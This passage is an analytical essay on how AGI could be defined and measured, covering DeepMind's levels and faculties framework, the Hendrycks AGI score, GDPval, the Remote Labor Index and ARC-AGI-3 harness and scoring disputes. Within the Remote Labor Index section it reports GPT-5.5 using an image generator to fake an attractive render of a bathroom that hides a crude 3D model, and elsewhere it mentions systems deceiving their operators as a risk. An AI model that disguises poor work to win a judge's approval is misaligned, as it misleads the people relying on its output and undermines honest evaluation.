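Morris and colleagues have committed themselves to much more than OpenAI has. They can't call a system AGI just because it beats every biologist at one task. If a system matches the median skilled adult at nearly everything, they have to call it a Competent AGI, even if it lacks a body, consciousness or paying customers. But they don't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass or which tools are allowed, and they don't say who would judge the result or what would follow from it. OpenAI has committed to little beyond the names and order of its five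 stages, which it said it might adjust. It could declare AGI at stage 3, at stage 5 or never without contradicting its list.

Legg now uses a simpler scale than the grid he helped write. It runs from minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people perform, through full AGI, which can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories, to superintelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Legg said after Astra's launch that this forecast stood and that it was too early to declare AGI. He added that, in his view, Astra didn't meet OpenAI's definition either.

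Legg deserves credit for keeping to a dated forecast when others were announcing AGI. But "tasks most people typically perform" still requires someone to decide which tasks count and what the pass marks are, as the grid does. 凤凰网 also gives OpenAI's definition as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* labour. The word "cognitive" isn't in OpenAI's charter, and adding it settles the argument between Ana and Ben.

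### Levels or a single line

Using several levels instead of a single cut-off lowers the stakes of each disagreement. Suppose a $1 billion payment depends on a score out of 100, and the measurement could be off by 5 points either way. With a single cut-off, two companies can dispute the whole $1 billion if the score falls within 5 points of it, a range that covers a tenth of the scale. With four well-spaced cut-offs worth $250 million each, the disputable range grows to four-tenths of the scale, but only $250 million is in dispute at a time. If every score is equally likely, the average amount in dispute is $100 million in both cases.

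Levels make disputes smaller but more frequent. This is usually better, because a company has less reason to distort a test result for $250 million than for $1 billion. Levels also let people plan different responses to different risks. Morris and colleagues associate widespread job losses with Expert AGI, and expect many of the most extreme risks, such as systems deceiving their operators, at Virtuoso level and above. A government that waited for a single AGI announcement might act too late on job losses or too early on the extreme risks.

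But some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a licence covers a new model or whether a company needs permission to release it. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can rule on a contractual right or a regulatory trigger that depends on AGI until someone has defined the category. Lawmakers already set thresholds for maturity, even though it develops gradually and differs from person to person. They set one age for driving, another for voting and sometimes a third for buying alcohol.

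A contract could similarly end a licence at Competent AGI while a safety law applied from Expert AGI. The drafters of each would have to specify the tasks, the share of them the system must pass, the comparison group and the tools allowed. Naming only the level would move the dispute from the meaning of "AGI" to the meaning of "Competent".

The DeepMind grid has six levels of performance, but it classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their criticism seems right, because a system that is excellent at 40% of cognitive tasks doesn't fit well in either column, yet moving it from one to the other changes its label from "Expert Narrow AI" to "Expert AGI".

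### Must people agree on the word?

Some researchers object to the concept of AGI itself. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that people who use the term appear to share a goal when they don't. These people disagree over values, such as whether economic usefulness should count above everything else, and more data about models won't resolve those disagreements. The paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and give more people a say in choosing them.

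Aguilera Briones reaches a similar diagnosis by drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described concepts in politics, art and morality that competent people dispute endlessly because using them also involves a value judgement. The study uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on capability rankings, profiles of mental abilities or learning efficiency, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another researcher might get somewhat different results.

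One defense of levels is that people can use them without agreeing on what "AGI" means. Two people can agree that a system matches the median skilled adult on 80% of a named list of tasks, even if only one of them would call it AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the DeepMind scheme as a serious alternative to their view and concede that it arguably reduces the false appearance of consensus. They still reject it, partly because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the term carries so much cultural weight that even careful researchers who use it add to the hype.

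The first objection applies to AGI as a research goal. It is much weaker against AGI as a term in a contract or a public claim, where people need to know what the term means whether or not they think anyone should be building it. The worry about hype is harder to dismiss. DeepMind's researchers gave the label "Emerging AGI" to chatbots that they thought were well short of what most people mean by AGI, and a headline could easily leave out "Emerging". They could have called the same rows levels of general capability without losing anything.

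The reply also has a limit, because people who agree on a level must first have agreed on a list of tasks, and that choice involves values too. Someone who cares about jobs will want tasks that employers pay for, while tasks that test whether a system can learn something new will matter more to someone who cares about science. Levels bring this disagreement into the open before anyone has a result to defend, though they don't settle it.

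Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a good argument for settling criteria early, even though they would rather drop the term "AGI". They complain that AI researchers present exploratory findings as if they had planned to test for them, and that a concept as vague as AGI makes it harder to tell what anyone is claiming. Heart researchers tackled the same problem by registering their outcomes in advance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for several specific goals also suggests a way to commit without waiting for agreement on a definition. Before releasing a model, a company could write down what would count as AGI under three rival definitions and promise to publish whether the model met each one.

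## Turning a definition into tests and pass marks

To do that for three definitions, the company would need three tests, each with a pass mark. Researchers have been trying to develop such tests since 2025. Some have given AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists give people, some want to compare the systems with the full range of human scores, and others have given the systems paid work.

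### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by giving many people a wide variety of tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Marcus, whose own definition had put no number on "comparable" reliability, is a co-author.

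The table shows an example of a test for each ability, with the points they gave GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
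| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
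| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These profiles are now out of date, though the project website still presents the same two models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, and checking that forecast would require testing the models of late 2026. Astra's success on FrontierMath wouldn't raise the score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The score measures how many human abilities a system has, not how far it surpasses people in any of them.

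AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article presenting the framework, puts GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". That is true of its points, but gaining the missing 43 points could take one breakthrough or several, and we can't tell which from the score.

The pass mark is harder to defend than the list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Suppose an ordinary graduate would score 85. An AI that scored 90, and at least matched the graduate in every ability, would meet the definition but miss the pass mark of 100. Anyone who wants to use this score in a commitment should first give the tests to a few hundred graduates.

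Anyone committing to the evidence in advance would also have to choose the exact tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders use the best tests available, so that a company can't get a high score by training on one fixed set of questions. But two graders can then follow the same instructions and reach different totals.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Because the ten abilities carry equal weight, the total score is their mean. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would have a mean of 90%. Its lowest score would be 0%, and so would its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. If the pass mark were 85%, the system would count as AGI by its mean, but not by its lowest score or its geometric mean.

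| Score in the weakest ability (the other nine at 100%) | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

The missing ability barely lowers the mean. The geometric mean is too sensitive near zero, since one lucky answer that raised the memory score from 0 to 1% would raise the overall score from 0 to 63%.

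These methods belong to one family, the generalised means. A generalised mean raises each score to a power *p*, takes the mean of the results, and raises that mean to the power 1/*p*. It is the ordinary mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the lowest score as *p* becomes increasingly negative. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets 0.9^(1/*p*), which is 90% when *p* is 1, 81% when *p* is 1/2 and 35% when *p* is 1/10. GPT-5's 57% falls to 49% when *p* is 1/2.

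*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the result over a range of values of *p*. GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure, compared with a plain mean of 58% in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. This method replaces the choice of a single value of *p* with the choice of a range.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a 90% overall score and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. That is good advice for researchers, but a contract or a public promise needs a yes-or-no answer. Since their definition requires versatility, a minimum score in every ability fits it better than a mean, which lets a high score in algebra compensate for having no memory.

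Giving the ten abilities equal weight is also not fully neutral, because the skills within them carry different weights. Recognising speech earns up to 4 points, as many as avoiding made-up facts and twice as many as deduction.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is the most disputable in its profile. People already work around the gap by giving a model a long context window, so it can take in more text at once, or a store of documents to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as long-term memory.

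This looks arbitrary. Morris and colleagues' first principle was to judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses. A person who asks a model for this morning's address has no reason to care whether the model found it in its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject some additions but accept others, suggesting that real long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

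Their best reply is that the workarounds fail when a task gets long. Filling a huge context window takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they argue that it won't work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Searching documents retrieves facts, which is only part of learning. Similarly, a man with severe amnesia could look up an address in his notebook, but he would struggle to learn carpentry from it, because much of what a carpenter learns never gets written down.

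The reply is convincing about carpentry, but it is a prediction about performance, so a longer test could settle it without banning notebooks. Testers could spend 20 working days teaching a system an unfamiliar company's procedures and correcting its mistakes, then give it new cases ten days later. The system could use any form of memory, and it would deserve the points if notes turned out to be enough.

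The dispute couldn't have changed the verdict on GPT-5. Full credit for memory storage would have added 10 points and full credit for avoiding made-up facts another 4, raising its score from 57 to 71. But if a model had full marks in everything else, whether it counted as AGI would depend on how the dispute was settled.

### DeepMind's comparison with a human sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's March 2026 framework, takes the opposite view on memory. It assesses how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Legg and Morris co-wrote the framework with others, and it fills in much of what their earlier grid of levels left open.

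The framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. To assess a system, testers would:

1. give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen and having an independent party check the results;
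2. give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school;
3. work out, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system beats.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The DeepMind researchers don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI, and they want further scrutiny even of a system with the last one.

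As on the earlier grid, scoring above the median in every faculty is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. The actual share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but many people with demanding jobs would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A commitment could instead require a system to reach, for example, the 25th percentile in every faculty and the median in most. Whoever makes the commitment would have to choose the rule beforehand, because the framework doesn't specify one.

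Much of the framework had no tests when it came out. With the launch of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks in the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. NoCode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on Hacker News, a forum, that another winning entry was AI-generated. The complaints are weak evidence that it was, and a benchmark written by AI could still be good.

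*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon's account of Turn Bench, shows how far the field has to go. Turn Bench won the prize for executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. A small model, Claude Haiku, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", but concluded that it had to finish what it had started, and lost its chance to recover.

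All five people who tried the games found them easy. That makes a model's failure informative, but five people are too few to place a model on a human scale. A system at the 99th percentile would beat five randomly chosen people 95% of the time, and one at the 80th percentile would do so 33% of the time. Testers would need hundreds of people to tell the two systems apart with any confidence.

DeepMind has since turned to reliability, which Marcus had accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of dropping. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly (2026) announced a benchmark of 544 simple prompts and another contest. Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not rule out occasional failures. If the prompts were a random sample of simple requests, a model that failed one request in 180 would have about a 5% chance of getting all 544 right. That failure rate may be acceptable for recipes, but not for drug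 doses.

### Testing AI on paid work

Neither framework tests the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave work out because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They make the same objection to the profit-based definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. The obvious test for the charter's definition is to give AI real work and ask experienced people to judge the results.

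OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks publicly. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September. The model took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it was more efficient but not necessarily better at the work.

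A score that counts ties along with wins is easy to misread. If judges called a fifth of comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 60% of the time, so a model could score 55% and still be worse than the professionals. But the model scored 74%, which means it lost only 26% of comparisons and won more often than it lost unless nearly half were ties. On this sample of tasks, AI probably outperforms experienced professionals on average.

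The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives a very different picture. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects that took professionals over 6,000 hours, an average of about 25 hours per project. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, 3D design, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

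The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, which isn't a whole number of projects out of 240. Some of the rise came from a better setup, including a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work. These results predate Astra.

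A company that had committed to declaring AGI at 50% on GDPval could have declared it before Astra existed, while one that had chosen 50% on the Remote Labor Index would have been far short in July. Both could have said they were testing the charter. The kind of work is the more likely reason for the difference, since animation and 3D models require an agent to operate specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. Project length is probably not the main reason, because success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as the hours a human would need rise.

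The choice of judge can make as much difference as the choice of work. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those from human judges. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen how crude the 3D model was. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but with a pass mark of 15%, it would have passed both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, while human judges would have failed them.

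### How much work is "most"?

Both benchmarks sample only work that people can do at a computer, which limits what even a perfect score could show. In the country that Ana and Ben argued about, computer work takes up 40% of paid hours but earns 67% of pay, because it pays three times as much as other work. A perfect score would therefore cover most work when measured by pay, but not when measured by hours. To get past half of all pay, a model would have to outperform people in more than three-quarters of computer work. If computer work paid only one and a half times as much as other work, it would earn exactly half of all pay, and no result on either benchmark could satisfy Ben.

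An average win rate also doesn't measure the share of work in which a model outperforms people. Suppose five occupations earn the same total pay, and a model wins every comparison with people in two of them and 45% in each of the other three, with no ties. Its average is 67%, but it outperforms people only in occupations that earn 40% of the pay. A model that won 55% in each occupation would have a lower average but outperform people in all five.

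The result also depends on whether the test counts tasks or jobs. A model that is better than people at nine of the ten tasks in every job outperforms them at 90% of tasks but can't take over any job. The charter's word "work" suggests counting tasks, but "highly autonomous" is hard to reconcile with needing a person for the tenth task in every job.

A usable pass mark for Ana's reading might be that the model wins more comparisons than it loses in kinds of work that together earn over half of all pay for computer work. The commitment would use wages from the year it was written, so that falling wages couldn't reverse the verdict as they could for Ben. Ben could apply the same rule to all paid work, but he would then need to test nursing and plumbing too.

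### Declaring too early or too late

With any pass mark, a system that isn't AGI can pass, or one that is can fail. Moving the mark makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a test that wrongly fails a capable system 5% of the time. Another system lacks one of the abilities, but the test for that ability wrongly passes it 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chances of each system being declared AGI are:

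| Rule | System with all ten abilities | System that lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten tests | 60% | 13% |
| Pass at least nine | 91% | 69% |
| Pass all ten, using better tests (1% and 5% errors) | 90% | 5% |

If a system must pass all ten tests, a real AGI will fail 40% of the time. Allowing one failure nearly eliminates this error, but then most systems that lack an ability also pass. Better tests reduce both errors, so it makes sense to spend money on them before arguing about the pass mark.

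Once the tests are as good as they can be, the pass mark should depend on which mistake is worse. Suppose acting on a false declaration causes a loss of *E*, failing to act on a real AGI causes a loss of *L*, and the probability that the system is AGI is *p*. Acting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, or when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). The probability must therefore exceed 10% if missing a real AGI is nine times as bad as acting on a false declaration, and 90% if the reverse is true.

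In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, passing a test named beforehand raised the probability of AGI to 66%. That would be ample reason to add safeguards if missing an AGI were the worse error, but not enough to end a valuable licence if falsely declaring one were worse. People who agree on the evidence can therefore still want different pass marks, as long as each mark is tied to its own consequence.

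### Do the tests measure what they are named after?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult English may measure reading ability instead. No pass mark can fix this, because a higher one would only require better reading.

Tests designed for people may not measure the same abilities in a model. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities come from patterns in how people's scores vary together, and a model's scores may follow other patterns. A person who can hold a long list of digits in mind can usually do related tasks, but a model might manage only the digits. As zxsimon notes, decades of research link people's test results to how well they do at work, but little such research exists for language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers still have to show how its faculties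 relate to real tasks.

Speed is a good example of the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10 of their 100 points, so a company could raise its system's AGI score by installing faster chips. The DeepMind researchers would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Measuring it separately seems better for a definition of general intelligence, though an employer would rightly care about speed as well.

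The economic benchmarks fit their names better, but they still measure less than the names suggest. GDPval's occupations include police supervisors, but a model that drafts a better duty roster than a supervisor may still be unable to run the shift. The Remote Labor Index covers self-contained freelance projects, whereas much remote work consists of attending meetings, adapting to changing instructions and handling colleagues' requests on deadline. A 50% automation rate on the index therefore wouldn't mean that half of remote jobs had disappeared.

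One way to check validity is to predict something new from a score and test the prediction. The Center for AI Safety did this with the time horizon, a popular measure that rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it can reliably complete. If longer tasks are harder for AI, success on the Remote Labor Index should fall as projects get longer. Instead, it stayed flat or rose slightly. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Longer programming tasks are harder for AI, so time horizons may still work well for programming. But anyone who promises to declare AGI once a model can do a month of human work would need to specify the kind of work, because a model that can do a month of programming might still fail at much shorter tasks in other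 fields.

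## Fixing test conditions and planning for saturated benchmarks

Even when a test is valid and its pass mark is agreed, the same model can pass or fail depending on the harness used. The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Less than six months earlier, no leading model had scored above 1%, so anyone who had tied an AGI declaration to this benchmark would also have needed a plan for models saturating it that quickly.

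### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The benchmark grew out of a definition that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by Chollet, Mike Knoop and colleagues, that definition counts a system as generally intelligent if it can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. The Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Knoop started in 2024, now describes AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so a model that has memorised every textbook but learns slowly wouldn't qualify.

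The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used still puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third benchmark, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so general knowledge is little help. The Foundation published 25 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition.

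To get a human baseline, it paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people attempting each one. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they played it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

The model's score on a level is the square of its efficiency. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, its efficiency is 50% and it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the total, and an unfinished level scores zero. A total of 62.7% could therefore come from a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than people, or from one that matched people on some levels and did not finish the others.

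ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". This is true in that at least two people finished each game, but a typical person would score much less. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimated from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. So a promise to declare AGI at "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could have meant 48% or 100%. Astra's lower score falls between the two, although it comes from a different set of games.

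### Two harnesses, two scores

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.50%. In May the Foundation reviewed 160 replays of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the low scores to three recurring mistakes.

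In July OpenAI found another cause. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that kept the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which showed that the harness had caused part of the model's apparent inability to learn.

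The Foundation therefore tested Astra both ways. The Foundation's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Using the standard harness is like playing a chess game in which an equally good player takes over after every move with only the last player's notes, while using the adapter is like having one player play the whole game.

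ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run on the semi-private games. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
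| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score, and its worst run beats its best run with the standard harness by 34 points. Strangely, Astra scores 35.2% on the standard harness with no reasoning, twice its score at low effort. I suspect that a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

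### Which number should a commitment have named?

Someone who wrote a commitment in April would probably have relied on the Foundation's official leaderboard, and so would have used the 62.7% score. *ARC-AGI-3* said that official scores would use no harness and that every model would get the same instructions. But this rule was meant to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, and OpenAI developed retained reasoning and compaction for general use.

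Chollet accepted this distinction in the dispute over Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that different companies' models would then run under different conditions.

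I think the adapter gives the better measure of what Astra can do, because the people in the baseline also remembered their thinking from a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. Still, anyone who had committed to the official score in April should have reported that Astra fell short, and applied Chollet's rule from the next model onwards. They should also have checked the Foundation's definition of beating the benchmark, which required human-level efficiency averaged across all the private games. Astra's published scores cover only the 55 semi-private games.

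Harnesses need a rule because a good harness can greatly raise almost any model's score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. In July it scored 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, two models older than Astra. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with the second model and kept the better result. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours. That is higher than Astra's 62.7%, though under different conditions, and it would be odd to conclude that the small model is closer to AGI.

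Such gains may not carry over to new games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. It is harder to decide whether to allow general-purpose software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its kit, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Anyone can use the kit, but Anthropic doesn't provide it as a setting, so a commitment should specify whether such third-party software counts.

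The budget can also determine the result. ARC Prize's official testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and all twelve Astra runs cost more. Under a commitment with the same cap, no Astra result would have been valid.

Cost also matters to the definition of AGI, because "as efficiently as a human" doesn't specify which resource to measure. The Foundation chose to count actions, and by that measure Astra was much more efficient than people. It was far less efficient in dollars, since the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

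A workable condition might be "one run on unseen games, for at most $50,000, with any settings that are available to every customer and were not built for this benchmark". That would have settled the dispute over Astra.

### A test that its authors say proves nothing

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It maintained that position after Astra's result, but it is fair to ask what the Foundation had committed to.

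The Foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games even with the standard harness, so by its standard a model that can't solve them isn't AGI. But a pass doesn't oblige the Foundation to declare a model AGI, and it hadn't specified what a model must do after passing. Its commitment is therefore useful for rejecting premature claims of AGI but can't establish a correct one.

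A pass is still evidence, even if it isn't proof. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 systems are AGI, and that all 300 pass. If only 5% of the other systems pass too, a pass raises the chance that a system is AGI from 30% to 90%. If 60% of them pass, it raises the chance to only 42%. The Foundation didn't estimate in advance how many systems that aren't AGI would pass, so readers couldn't tell from its warning how much a pass should change their minds.

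Many systems may be able to pass without being AGI. The Foundation points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day Astra came out, Marcus called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Yet Chollet did treat the result as evidence. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he brought forward his forecast for AGI. If he had written in March how far a pass within a year would move that forecast, readers could have checked whether he reacted consistently.

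The Foundation also got an important prediction wrong. It expected that AI systems able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people, because they would explore less intelligently. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The Foundation deserves credit for reporting this. Its mistake also shows the risk of basing a criterion on the one thing that machines seem certain to do badly.

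### Scores that changed after launch

OpenAI's announcement shows why a commitment should also fix when a score becomes final. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a competitor, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, based on a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

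Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They added that OpenAI's technical documentation gave hardly any details of its test for made-up answers, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said there could be a more innocent explanation, because a company may still be changing the model version, harness and grading in the last hours before a launch, which shifts the scores. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

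The evidence is inconclusive. A drop of almost ten points for a competitor is more than a few points of noise, and TNW found that most of the changes favoured Astra. But OpenAI also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test, and it raised Sol's score, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. One change has a simple explanation. A draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the Foundation's result at maximum effort, while the launch page used the slightly better result at high effort. Chen's suggestion that companies explain every revision would help whichever account is right.

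Rerunning a test can greatly raise a model's chance of passing when its true score is near the pass mark, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the true score is 78.5%, the pass mark is 80%, and random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points. The model passes on a single run 23% of the time. If the company runs the test six times and reports the best result, the model passes 79% of the time.

Careless comparison did more damage than any of these revisions. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. When both used the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

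### How quickly the ARC benchmarks saturated

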